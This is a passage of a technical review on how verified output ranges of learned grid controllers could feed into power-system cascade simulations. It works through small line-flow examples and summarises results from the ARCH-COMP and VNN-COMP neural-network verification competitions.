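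Joining the sets allows every combination of generator states, so the calculation discards information about which states occur together, just as with the three batteries. El-Guindy and colleagues write that their method preserves the correlation between machines, but it accounts for their influence on one another only through the range of voltages. The formula in the third step also has no term for the error in its linear approximation of the network equations, although Althoff's 2014 method had one. The guarantee is therefore strict only if the margin in the guess is wide enough to cover that error.

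Yue and Yogarathnam report that when this approach was applied to connected microgrids, getting the guesses and the computed ranges to agree took significant parameter tuning. They attribute the difficulty to the algebraic variables, which belong to different subsystems but must converge together. A whole-system calculation does not have this problem.

They solved this by rewriting the network as differential equations, with line currents as state variables. Currents then take time to change, so each subsystem can respond to its neighbors with a delay. The new equations add state variables, and their 2020 model did not yet include line or load capacitance. They tested the divided version on networked microgrids and the whole-system version on a 16-generator, 68-bus model.

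None of these power-system studies included a learned controller, and they covered the moments after a disturbance, not a sequence of outages.

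## Passing an envelope to a cascade model

An ordinary cascade model takes one number from the controller in each round, such as a battery order of 31 MW. An envelope supplies a range or a set instead, so the simulation has to carry sets of line flows, and sometimes several versions of the grid, from one round to the next.

No published study appears to have passed a learned controller's envelope to a cascade model. According to *Beyond Binary Controllability* (2026), power systems researchers have mainly used reachable sets for transient stability assessment and formal verification. The closest work is *DAE-Embedded Neural Control Verification for Shipboard Microgrids under Transient Shocks* (2026), which treats a ship's electrical equations as an extra layer of the controller's network and runs linear relaxation backward through both. It covers sudden disturbances but not sequences of outages.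 Most of the parts a cascade model would need exist separately, and small examples can show how they fit together.

### Two parallel lines

A city draws 184 MW over two identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 MW. A battery in the city charges at u MW (a negative u means it discharges), so each line carries 92 + 0.5u MW. The battery's controller sets u = 10p(x), where p is the two-neuron network used earlier to compare bounding methods and x lies between −1 and 1.

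| Bound on p | Range of p | u (MW) | Flow on each line (MW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True range | [0, 1] | 0 to 10 | 92 to 97 | Both hold |
| Linear relaxation, best slopes | [0, 1] | 0 to 10 | 92 to 97 | Both hold |
| Zonotopes | [0, 1.5] | 0 to 15 | 92 to 99.5 | Both hold |
| Intervals | [−1, 2] | −10 to 20 | 87 to 102 | Undecided |

With the interval bound, the flow range extends from below the 100 MW limit to above it. A component with such a range is an undecided trip, because the model cannot determine whether it fails. A line can overload only if u is above 16. If one line then trips, the other has to carry 184 + u, which is more than 200 MW, so it trips too and the city loses its supply.

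The zonotope bound on p is 50% too high, but it is still sufficient, because any upper bound up to 1.6 is enough. A modeler can therefore start from the line limits, which require u to be at most 16, and have the verifier check only whether p can exceed 1.6. Branch and bound usually completes this check faster than it finds a tight range.

*Optimizing Flexibility in Power Systems by Maximizing the Region of Manageable Uncertainties* (2024) describes a way to compute this kind of margin for a whole network. In one test, power injections could vary by up to 45% from their nominal values. The calculation took about 63 seconds and guaranteed that the network could handle a variation of about 41%.

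### Forms of hand-over

The simplest method is to pass one fixed range. The analyst runs the verifier once over the whole region, and the cascade model uses 0 to 10 MW in every round. This discards all the simulation's information about the state. If x lies between −0.8 and −0.4, the true order is between 2 and 6 MW, but the cascade model still uses 0 to 10 MW.

A fixed range for u also discards the link between the order and the other effects of x. Suppose x measures how far the city's demand has fallen below the forecast, and each unit of x takes 4 MW off each line, so that each line carries 92 − 4x + 0.5u. The controller charges the battery more when demand is low, so the two effects partly cancel, and the true flow stays between 93 and 97 MW. With the fixed range, the calculation combines the highest demand with the fastest charging and returns 88 to 101 MW, which leaves it undecided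 whether the line trips.

A band around a linear rule keeps this link. The zonotope calculation for p gives

u = 7.5 + 5x + e, with e between −2.5 and 2.5

Substituting this into the flow gives 95.75 − 1.5x + 0.5e, which ranges from 93 to 98.5 MW, so both lines hold. To use a band, the cascade model must track x as well as the flows. Bands work poorly for a controller that switches sharply between two modes, because no single linear function is close to both, so the range of e has to be wide. In that case, the analyst can use a different band in each part of the region.

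A band can also cover the difference between two controllers. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) uses a neural network to approximate the real controller, which solves an optimization problem at every moment. It computes a box of reachable states for the network and enlarges the box by a ball to allow for the approximation error.

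A tube gives a separate range for each time interval. For example, the battery might charge at 0 to 2 MW in the first minute after an outage and at 5 to 10 MW from the fifth minute on. The tube records when each range applies but usually not how the range depends on the state. It also allows a power order that jumps between its edges every second, even if no battery could follow it.

Each tube describes one configuration of the grid, so every outage needs a new tube, which is practical only if the calculation is fast. In *Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation*, Ajeyemi, Colot and colleagues (2026) computed tubes spanning several seconds in about 0.1 seconds for a modified 39-bus grid. They reduced the grid to a linear model and separated its motion into oscillating and non-oscillating parts. They bounded the non-oscillating parts with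 intervals and enclosed the oscillating parts in discs, which do not widen when rotated.

The study's uncertain inputs were loads and other injections within fixed limits, and a battery controller's envelope could enter the calculation in the same way. The study did not include a learned controller or a cascade. Its guarantee covers the linear model, and the researchers compared the tubes with detailed simulations to check how well that model matches a more realistic grid.

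### A table of cells

A table divides the region into cells and stores a separate output set for each. The main example is *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019). The system in that paper is loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of possible collisions. Once a second, it gives the pilot one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at least 1,500 feet per minute".

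Four variables describe an encounter: the other aircraft's relative altitude, the pilot's climb rate, the seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. For each previous advisory, a separate network with five hidden layers of 20 neurons scores the nine possible next advisories. The system issues the one with the highest score.

Julian and Kochenderfer divided these variables into 3.65 million cells. For every cell and every advisory, they used a verifier to check whether that advisory could have the highest score anywhere in the cell. The 32.8 million queries took 175 CPU-hours, or about 0.02 seconds each. They then followed the encounter forward from 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation:

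1. Start with every cell in which no advisory is in force.
2. For each cell in the current set, look up the possible advisories.
3. For each advisory, compute every altitude and climb rate that the aircraft could have one second later, allowing for a range of pilot accelerations.
4. Mark every cell that overlaps the result. The marked cells form the next set.

When the countdown reached zero, the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in every marked cell. The system is therefore safe in the model as long as the pilot's acceleration stays within the assumed range. The proof failed when the model allowed accelerations of up to half of gravity.

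A table suits a cascade study because the analyst has to run the verification only once. Julian and Kochenderfer also tested a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. One verifier filled its 341,523-cell table in 73 seconds, and computing the reachable sets afterward took a few seconds. A study with more than a billion double outages, like the one by Titz and colleagues, could hardly run a verifier in every round, but it could look up a table.

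Sampling can't replace the verifier. For the car, sampling 100 random states in each cell missed a possible action in one cell, so the resulting table was unsound. Running time also depended heavily on the choice of verifier. Reluplex, which is also sound, needed almost 16 hours to produce the same table.

The table loses all detail finer than a cell. If the next states touch only the corner of a cell, the calculation still adds the whole cell, which is a form of the wrapping effect. If a cell appears in its own next set, it remains in every later set. In the car example, this would have made the car seem to get stuck on the hill, so Julian and Kochenderfer split such cells until none led back to itself. The result was still conservative, because they proved that the car reaches the top with disturbances of up to 0.25 in its control input, while in simulations with the worst disturbances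 it did so for anything below 0.5.

Because the tables divide a region evenly, they also grow quickly with the number of measurements. Newer methods, including the one for ships, bound the network and the plant together. This keeps more of the link between state and output, but the analyst must repeat the calculation when the grid changes.

### One round with sets

Grid engineers convert controller orders into line flows with distribution factors, which *Voltage-sensitive distribution factors for contingency analysis and topology optimization* (2025) calls standard tools. A power transfer distribution factor is the change in a line's flow when one more megawatt enters the grid at one point and leaves at another. A line outage distribution factor describes how a failed line's flow shifts to another line. These factors usually rely on the DC approximation, which is valid when voltages are close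 to their set points and losses and loads are moderate.

Suppose two substations, N and S, supply a city, C. Three electrically identical lines join N to C, S to C and N to S. An extra megawatt from N sends 2/3 MW along the direct line and 1/3 MW by way of S. N supplies 150 MW plus u₁ from a battery, and S supplies 90 MW plus u₂ from another battery. A power station in the city adjusts to any change in the total. The flows are

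N–S: 20 + (u₁ − u₂)/3

N–C: 130 + (2u₁ + u₂)/3

S–C: 110 + (u₁ + 2u₂)/3

One round of the cascade then goes as follows:

1. Find the cells that the current range of states touches. Suppose it touches two cells in the first controller's table and one in the second's.
2. Collect the output sets. If the two cells for u₁ give 6 to 14 MW and 10 to 18 MW, then u₁ lies between 6 and 18. Suppose the cell for u₂ gives −9 to 3 MW.
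3. Compute each line's flow range. For the highest flow, use the top of an order's range if its factor is positive and the bottom if it is negative. For the lowest flow, do the opposite.
4. Compare each range with the line's limit. The line holds if the whole range is within the limit, trips if the whole range is above it, and is undecided otherwise.

| Line | Limit (MW) | Flow range (MW) | Result |
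|---|---|---|---|
| N–S | 50 | 21 to 29 | Holds |
| N–C | 140 | 131 to 143 | Undecided |
| S–C | 125 | 106 to 118 | Holds |

If N–C holds, the cascade ends. If N–C trips, N–S has to carry all of N's output, 156 to 168 MW, and S–C 237 to 261 MW. Each range is entirely above its line's limit, so both lines trip. The city therefore loses either nothing or all the power it receives from N and S.

The top of N–C's range requires u₁ = 18 and u₂ = 3 at the same time. If the two controllers always keep their total at 9 MW, the flow on N–C is 133 + u₁/3, which ranges from 135 to 139 MW, and the line does not trip.

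To keep this constraint, the modeler can pass a zonotope instead of two separate ranges, or bound the flow itself. If both networks read measurements from the same region, a verifier can treat (2u₁ + u₂)/3, a weighted sum of their outputs, as one more layer and compute its range directly. These weights change after every outage, so the analyst has to repeat the calculation in each round instead of using a table made in advance.

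### Interval power flow

Engineers could compute flows from uncertain inputs well before learned controllers became a concern. In the DC model, step 3 gives the exact range of flow on each line when the inputs vary independently. The full AC equations are harder because they are nonlinear and include voltages and reactive power. Plain interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on their solutions, for the same reason it does in a neural network.

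Vaccaro, Canizares and Villacci (2010), in *An Affine Arithmetic-Based Methodology for Reliable Power Flow Analysis*, wrote each quantity as a center plus multiples of shared unknowns, much like the factors of a zonotope. Some of these unknowns stand for uncertain data and others for approximations in the calculation. They reported better results than earlier interval methods. *A novel affine arithmetic method to solve optimal power flow problems* (2014) extended this to uncertain wind and solar generation and tested it on a 30-bus grid and a real European grid with 1,211 buses. *A range arithmetic-based optimization model for power flow analysis under interval uncertainty* instead finds the lower and upper limits by solving two optimization problems, and includes the generators' voltage controls and reactive power limits.

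A cascade model could use these methods in each round, but most keep the faster DC model. The flow ranges are then sound for the DC model only. *Synchronized states of power grids and oscillator networks by convex optimization* (2024) gives a rigorous bound for each line on the difference between the linear flow and the flow from the nonlinear equations for real power. These per-line bounds rest on an overall error bound, whose improved version appeared to be tight in a test with a million random sets of injections on a 30-bus grid.

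A modeler could widen each line's range by such a limit before comparing it with the line's capacity. In the two-line example, the true range ends at 97 MW, so an error of up to 3 MW would not change the result. The zonotope range ends at 99.5 MW, which allows an error of only 0.5 MW. A loose envelope also reduces the margin for errors in the modeled physics.

### Following undecided trips

An undecided trip leaves more than one possible next state, as in the set-valued models that Odunlami and colleagues recommend for ambiguous switching. Each undecided line can trip or hold, so m undecided lines give up to 2ᵐ next states. The maximum is 1,024 for ten lines and more than a million for twenty, and each of those states may have undecided trips of its own.

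Many of these combinations are impossible. In the two-line example, only two of the four can occur under a rule that trips every line above its limit, because the two lines always carry the same flow. Neither trips if u is at most 16, and both trip if u is higher. In general, if the flows depend on a single uncertain number, m limits cut its range into at most m + 1 parts, and each part has one outcome. If they depend on two, the limits are straight lines that cut a plane into at most 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 parts.

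| Undecided trips | All combinations | At most, with one uncertain number | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 16 | 26 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 56 | 176 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 211 | 1,351 |

The number of uncertain quantities therefore matters more than the number of undecided lines. These counts include uncertain loads and measurements as well as controller orders, and they assume exact limits. If a line near its limit may trip or hold at random, every combination of trips and holds is possible again.

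Following every possible successor loses no precision and can tighten the envelope. In the successor where the two lines trip, u must lie between 16 and 20 MW instead of between −10 and 20 MW. The modeler can also join successors that have the same lines out, which limits the growth in their number but loses a little precision.

Cascade researchers have usually avoided branching. Nazari and Varmazyari (2026), in *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems*, let only one line trip at a time because joint outages would multiply the number of states. Bienstock (2010), in *Optimal adaptive control of cascading power grid failures*, used a rule similar to an undecided trip. A line above its limit trips, a line in a band just below the limit trips with probability 1/2, and any other line holds. He added the band partly because different programs solving the same power flow could produce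 different cascades. His simulation picks one outcome at random rather than following both.

Merging all the successors into one set keeps the amount of computation constant, but the set quickly becomes too large to be useful. In the triangle of N, S and C, the flow on S–C is 106 to 118 MW if N–C holds and 237 to 261 MW if N–C trips, so in each case it is clear whether S–C trips. After merging, the range is 106 to 261 MW, which leaves it undecided whether S–C trips. The same is true of N–S, whose merged range is 21 to 168 MW.

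It is also unsound to assume that every undecided line trips and call the result the worst case. Suppose N supplies 30 MW and S supplies 90 MW, and the limits are 45 MW on N–C and 100 MW on S–C. N–C carries 50 MW and trips. Suppose also that N–S, which carries about 20 MW, is so close to its limit that its trip is undecided.

- If N–S trips as well, N loses its connection to the city. S–C carries 90 MW and holds, so the city loses 30 MW.
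- If N–S holds, N's power flows through S. S–C has to carry 120 MW and trips, and the city loses all 120 MW.

*Computing Optimal Control of Cascading Failure in DC Networks* (2017) notes that removing lines can make an overloaded network feasible and that shedding load can make a feasible network infeasible. This resembles Braess's paradox, in which an extra connection makes a network perform worse. In *Nodal Braess's Paradox and Inertia Destabilization* (2026), such behavior dominated simulated cascades in which both lines and nodes could fail, though making the lines more robust still reduced the number of failures.

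The modeler can also search directly for the worst outcome by solving a single optimization problem. Its variables include the controllers' orders, which may take any value in their envelopes, and an on/off variable for every line in every round. A grid with 46 lines and a cascade of five rounds needs 230 of these on/off variables. If the solver finishes, it returns the greatest possible loss of load for those envelopes, and if it stops early, it still returns a sound upper limit. The problem can become too large to solve. Bienstock expected a related problem, choosing the best load shedding over several rounds, to be extremely intractable even for medium-sized grids.

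Faster searches find damaging scenarios, which give only a lower limit on the worst loss possible in the model. In *Modeling and Identification of Worst-Case Cascading Failures in Power Systems*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2017) searched for the initial disturbance that causes the worst cascade on grids of 9 and 14 buses. Lin's algorithm in *Worst-Case Load Shedding in Electric Power Networks* (2017) looks for the most damaging set of line outages, but it may stop at a point that is only locally the worst. In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) likewise obtained a lower limit on the worst loss that a neural network can cause. An envelope study needs an upper limit, and the two limits together give a range for the worst case.

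Following a few likely branches can be enough to choose a response. *A Robust Optimization Approach for Terminating the Cascading Failure of Power Systems* (2019) describes a method that takes several possible cascade paths, each with its own set of allowed protective actions, and looks for a single action that belongs to every set.

### Time steps that do not match

The rounds of a cascade may be 10 to 20 minutes apart, while a battery controller may act every few seconds. Even a controller that acts once a minute issues 10 to 20 commands per round. An envelope for the last command alone would miss an overload in the middle of the round, so the envelope has to cover every command in the round.

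The DC model has a related gap because it computes only the flows after the grid has settled. *Control of cascading failures in dynamical models of power grids* (2022) considers grids whose flows are within limits before a fault and after the grid settles, but may exceed them in between. To catch failures caused by these temporary overloads, a modeler needs a tube of the flows during the transition.

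However, a brief overload doesn't always trip a line, so Bienstock compares the limit with a smoothed flow, αf + (1 − α) times the previous smoothed value, where f is the current flow and α is between 0 and 1. The smoothed value rises with both f and the previous smoothed value, so the modeler can smooth the two ends of a flow range separately. In the two-line example, with α = 0.5 and an earlier flow of 92 MW, an upper end of 102 MW gives smoothed values of 97, 99.5 and 100.75 MW. The trip is undecided only from the third round, when the smoothed upper end first exceeds the line's limit.

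Delays make the reachable sets larger. Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the pilot to follow any advisory from the previous three seconds, and the safety proof failed. For example, a pilot could climb after a late response to one advisory and then descend after a late response to the next. Preventing the system from reversing direction more than once restored the proof. Delayed battery orders also enlarge the sets, so the envelope has to include older orders that may still be in force.

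### Discrete actions and states outside the region

Some controllers choose from a list of actions. The policy that Zhou and colleagues trained, for example, either opens one line or does nothing. An envelope for this kind of controller is a list of the actions it might take somewhere in the region. A range would be meaningless, because no action lies halfway between opening line 3 and opening line 7.

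As in the collision-avoidance study, the verifier has to check each action separately, which means 47 queries per cell on a grid with 46 lines. Each action on the list also produces a different grid, so the simulation branches even before any trips occur. Three possible actions with four undecided trips after each may produce up to 48 successors.

A cascade may also reach a state that the envelope's region does not include. Using the output set of the nearest cell would be unsound. The modeler has a few options:

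- Run the verifier on a new region that contains the state.
- Use the equipment's physical limits as the envelope.
- Stop following that branch and report that its outcome is unknown.

Physical limits are sound if the equipment enforces them. *Power System CBFs* (2026) applies this argument to a safety filter whose output always stays inside a fixed box. The resulting tubes are valid for any filter behavior within the box, and on a test grid the tube stayed between 95% and 105% of normal voltage. However, such limits are often too wide to determine whether a line trips.

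An engineer can avoid the problem by limiting each measurement to the verified range before it reaches the network. A reading of 1.5 then becomes 1, and the envelope for [−1, 1] covers every possible reading. The controller then responds to an extreme state as it would to one at the edge of the region, which may lead to a worse decision, but that decision lies within the envelope.

### Why the result has no probability

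The simulation ends with a set of possible outcomes, which gives the greatest number of outages, the smallest and largest loss of load, and any line that trips in every case. For the triangle of N, S and C, the loss is either zero or between 237 and 261 MW. The calculation gives no probability for either outcome because the envelope contains no probabilities. If the trip is undecided only because the bounds are conservative, the larger loss may be impossible.

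Nazari and Varmazyari use a probabilistic model to calculate the expected load shed in a cascade, rather than a bound on it. They give each overloaded line a weight that rises with its overload, scale the weights to add up to 1, and treat them as the probabilities that each line trips next. The probability of a cascade path is the product of the probabilities of its successive trips. *Convex LMI optimization for the uncertain power flow analysis* (2018) criticizes probabilistic methods for uncertain power flow because they give distributions but no strict bounds.

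A modeler with a probabilistic rule for line trips can combine the two approaches. Under Zhou and colleagues' rule, the interval bound in the two-line example gives each line a trip probability between 0 and 4%. If the lines trip independently, the probability that at least one trips is at most about 8%. If one did, the other would carry about twice its limit and trip as well. The expected loss in that round is therefore at most about 14 MW of the city's 184 MW, and zero with the controller's true range.

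The same applies to the events that start a cascade, for which outage records can supply probabilities. If a storm has a 1% chance of taking out a given pair of lines and the set calculation bounds the resulting loss at 240 MW, that storm adds at most 2.4 MW to the expected loss.

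## What the tool competitions found

Two yearly contests compare verification tools on shared problems. ARCH-COMP, held with a workshop on verifying systems that mix smooth motion and sudden switches, has a category for plants controlled by neural networks. VNN-COMP tests verifiers on networks without a plant. Neither contest includes a cascade, but ARCH-COMP's neural control category shows how quickly computed reachable sets grow in practice.

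### How the closed-loop contest works

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round. Each task specifies the plant's equations, a trained network, how often the network acts, a set of starting states and a requirement. In the cruise-control task, for example, a car follows another that suddenly brakes, and a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. For five seconds, the gap between the cars must stay above 10 meters plus 1.4 times the follower's speed.

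The teams submit their tools as software packages, and the organizers run all of them on the same 64-core server. A tool can return one of three verdicts:

- **Verified:** the computed sets prove that the system meets the requirement from every starting state.
- **Falsified:** the tool found a starting state from which the system breaks the requirement.
- **Unknown:** the tool could establish neither.

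When CORA finds a violation in simulation, it computes a reachable set around that single run to confirm the violation, because simulated violations can be numerical errors.

The organizers want to show the range of existing methods, and they do not rank the tools. They acknowledge that the choice of tasks was a compromise that may favor some tools.

### Verdicts in 2026

Four tools took part in 2026. CORA passes polynomial zonotopes through the network and the plant. CROWN-Reach combines linear relaxation of the network with Taylor models of the plant, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models. immrax uses intervals or many-sided shapes together with CROWN's linear bounds. The competition had 12 tasks, but several came in more than one version, with different controllers or starting speeds. The table counts each version separately.

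| Tool | Attempted | Verified | Falsified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 1 | – |

The row for immrax leaves out one version because Sasaki and colleagues give two different verdicts for it. One of CORA's 14 proofs covers only a reduced set of starting states.

The results from CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach never contradicted each other. Since the tools bound the network in different ways, this is some evidence that their implementations are sound, at least on small problems.

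Finding a violation usually took much less time than proving that none exists. In the double-pendulum task, JuliaReach found a violation in one version in 0.4 seconds by starting from the highest value of every state variable. Proving that the other version had no violation took 825 seconds and required splitting the starting states into 72 subsets.

The verdicts barely changed from 2025, when the tasks and hardware were the same, and the hardest tasks are still unsettled even though some tools have become faster. JuliaReach became about three times faster on several tasks after its developers rewrote part of its code. Its time on one version of a task with a cart on a spring fell from 232 to 66 seconds. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) had also reported small speed gains for CORA and for NNV, a fifth tool that did not return in 2026.

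All the controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The airplane task has the most inputs and outputs, 12 and 6. The horizons are also short, at 50 control steps or fewer in 11 of the 12 tasks. By comparison, a battery controller that acts every five seconds would take 240 steps in one 20-minute round of a cascade.

### Where the sets grew too large

In the spacecraft-docking task, a network steers one craft toward another, acting once a second for 40 seconds. The craft's speed must never exceed 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for each meter of distance. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its reachable set grew uncontrollably, and the tool returned "unknown" after 95 seconds. JuliaReach could not prove the full task either. The craft's dynamics are linear, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, the only nonlinear one in the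 contest.

The starting states also leave little room for error. The closest one is about 99 meters away, where the speed limit is 0.403 m/s and the craft may already be moving at 0.396 m/s, so overestimating the speed by 2% makes the proof fail. JuliaReach succeeded when it halved the range of starting velocities, which lowers the top starting speed to 0.198 m/s, about half the limit.

CartPole has by far the longest horizon. A network moves a cart to balance a pole, acting every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 times. In the last two seconds, the cart's position, the pole's angle and its rate of turning must all stay within 0.001 of zero. The position and angle can each start up to 0.1 from zero, so the computed sets have to become 100 times narrower.

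This requirement is strict. Under the error recursion, if each step multiplies the radius of the sets by 0.98, it can add at most 0.00002 to that radius.

CORA completed the proof in 227 seconds, but only with the starting range of each of the four state variables cut to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. Covering the full range with sets of this size would take three per variable, or 81 in all. At 227 seconds each, they would take about five hours if the other 80 were as easy as the central one, which nobody has shown. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" on a task listed as "Balancing", which is apparently the same one. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high control frequency makes the methods more conservative.

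The quadrotor task shows the differences between the tools most clearly. The aircraft has 12 state variables, and its controller acts 50 times in five seconds to bring it to a target altitude. Six of the variables, the positions and velocities, start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4.

- CORA verified the task in 33 seconds.
- CROWN-Reach verified it in 3,466 seconds, after splitting the starting states into 1,024 subsets.
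- JuliaReach could not verify it. It succeeded in 10 seconds on a starting range of ±0.004.

JuliaReach's range is 100 times narrower in each of six variables, so covering the full set would take 10¹² pieces of that size. It isn't clear from the results why CORA did so much better. Polynomial zonotopes can represent how the state variables depend on each other, which probably helped, but the tools differ in many other ways.

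The verdicts alone don't fully show what each tool proved. The results list CORA's partial proof for CartPole as verified, with an asterisk, but list JuliaReach's partial proofs for the quadrotor and docking tasks as unknown.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The navigation task has two controllers for the same robot, which must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal area within six seconds. Both networks have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One comes from standard reinforcement learning and the other from set-based training, which works roughly as follows:

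1. Take a state from the training run and surround it with a set of nearby states.
2. Pass the whole set through the network, as a verifier would, to get a set of outputs.
3. Adjust the weights according to the whole output set instead of a single output.

The two-neuron controller from the earlier comparison of bounding methods shows why this can help. It computes p(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x). For x between −1 and 1, the single-neuron network 1 − ReLU(−x) gives exactly the same outputs. Interval arithmetic bounds the two-neuron version by [−1, 2] and the single-neuron version by [0, 1], which is the true range. Standard training doesn't favor either version, because it compares only their outputs. Training that also penalizes a wide computed range favors the single-neuron version. CORA's developers use zonotopes instead of intervals, but the principle is the same. Training on sets may also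 make the controller respond less steeply to small differences in state, which would shrink the true reachable sets as well.

The table gives the verification times for the two controllers.

| Tool | Standard training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 subsets | 22 s, 25 subsets |
| JuliaReach | Could not verify | 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result | 33 s, 225 subsets |

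CORA verified the set-trained controller about 180 times faster than the standard one, for which it had to split the starting states repeatedly. CROWN-Reach was only six times faster. The set-trained controller was easier for all the tools to verify, even though their methods are quite different, but this is a single pair of networks. Sasaki and colleagues also don't compare how well the two controllers drive, for example how much effort they use.

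Training image classifiers for guarantees lowers their accuracy on undisturbed images. Ladner and colleagues list two classifiers with the same design and the same set of images. The one built to withstand pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full range classified 83.5% of undisturbed images correctly, compared with 57.2% for the one built for changes of up to 8/255. A grid operator would want to know how much performance a controller loses in the same way before choosing it because it is easy to verify.

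### Proofs about a different loop

Eleven of the tasks use sample-and-hold control, in which a computer reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command constant until the next reading. immrax cannot model this and instead assumes continuous feedback, in which the network's output changes at every instant with the state.

The result for the single pendulum depends on whether control is sample-and-hold or continuous. The pendulum starts at an angle between 1.0 and 1.175 radians, and the angle must be between 0 and 1 radians from 0.5 seconds until the end of the first second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified the task with sample-and-hold control, where the network acts every 0.05 seconds. With continuous feedback, immrax found a run from the upper corner of the starting set that is outside the safe range at 0.5 seconds.

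Both results can be right. Suppose a state x changes at the rate u, and the controller sets u = −2x. With continuous feedback, x falls to 36.8% of its starting value in half a second. If each command is instead held for 0.05 seconds, every step multiplies x by 0.9, and x falls to 34.9% after ten steps. It falls further because each held command keeps the stronger correction from the start of its interval. A requirement that x fall to 36% within half a second would therefore be met with sample-and-hold control but not with continuous feedback.

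Holding a command can also destabilize a system. If the controller sets u = −50x, continuous feedback brings x almost to zero, while sample-and-hold control multiplies it by −1.5 at every step. A proof for continuous feedback therefore does not reliably apply to a digital controller unless the analyst also bounds the difference between the two.

The verdict from immrax on the attitude-control task, in which a network steers a rotating body, is unclear. Sasaki and colleagues list it as falsified in their results table but as verified in their text. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that immrax disagreed with the other tools on this task and the pendulum in 2025. Falsified is therefore more likely for 2026, but the verdict is too uncertain to use. The other three tools verified the task with sample-and-hold control.

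The aircraft-advisory task is also simplified. It uses the nine networks for warning pilots that Julian and Kochenderfer studied. Its requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools followed only one acceleration per second, under one of two rules. One rule always takes the middle of the permitted values, and the other takes the value that brings the aircraft closer together.

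For a starting climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified safety under the middle rule and found a violation under the closing rule. The middle rule's proof doesn't cover the original requirement. Even a proof under the closing rule would not be enough, because the worst choice in one second may not be part of the worst sequence over ten seconds. CORA and JuliaReach needed custom programs for this task, since neither supports controllers made of several networks that choose from a list of actions. A controller that opens and closes power lines would pose the same difficulty.

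### Networks without a plant

In VNN-COMP, tools must determine whether a network's output can enter a forbidden set for any input in a given region. Each problem covers one pass through the network, so error doesn't build up over time and the networks can be far larger. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which the smallest network had about 100 parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights) and the largest had 138 million. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

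The table gives the results for the contest's main track. A counterexample is an input that breaks the property.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 |
| CORA | 926 | 946 | 2 |
| nnenum | 810 | 786 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 317 | 55 |
| NNV | 747 | 354 | 0 |

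SobolBox, which infers safety from samples, gave most of the wrong answers. The exact count depends on how the organizers treat rounding, because the same input can produce slightly different outputs on different hardware. When they also scored the tools with a tolerance of one millionth on counterexamples, SobolBox had 437 wrong answers, CORA 20, NNV 19 and NeuralSAT 17, while alpha-beta-CROWN still had none.

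Some of these extra errors are not faults in the tools. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance changes the property being checked, so a proof of the original property and a counterexample to the relaxed one can both be correct. In 2026 the organizers still gave points for near misses but no longer used them to penalize another tool's proof.

One set of problems concerns power grids. Its networks predict generator settings for a given pattern of loads and have between 22 and 402 inputs. For all loads near a given pattern, the verifier has to show that the predicted settings don't violate four kinds of limits by more than a tolerance:

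- the power balance at each bus
- the thermal limits of the lines
- the output limits of the generators
- the voltage limits

The designers added the AC power-flow equations to the network as extra layers, including their sines and cosines. A verifier can then bound line flows directly instead of deriving them from a separate range for each generator. A cascade model needs this calculation in each round, but the problems cover only one round and include no trips or later states that depend on the result. The designers also adjusted the load ranges and tolerances so that a simple search would find no violation, so a high pass rate would not mean that such networks are generally safe. In 2025 these problems were in a secondary track, for problems that fewer than half of the teams had voted to include, and the table above does not count them.

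Three other benchmark sets are closer to behavior envelopes than their names suggest. One of them, LinearizeNN, tests whether the output of a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway stays within a given band around a linear rule. An analyst could pass the same kind of band to a cascade model. The controller's network has 203,000 parameters but only four inputs.

The cersyve and LSNC-ReLU benchmark sets build the plant's equations into the network and check conditions over a single step. For cersyve, one condition is that states in a certain set stay in it at the next step. A proof of this holds for any number of steps, so the growth that made the tools fail on CartPole does not arise. The hard part is instead finding such a set, which the designers do by training another network. The cersyve tasks have between two and six state variables.

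The contest grew in 2026. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools and 3,618 problems on 553 networks. alpha-beta-CROWN won again, and Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second. A new format for stating problems can also describe properties that involve several networks, or several uses of the same network. An analyst needs this to verify two controllers on one grid together, or one controller over several steps.

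### What a grid modeler can take from the contests

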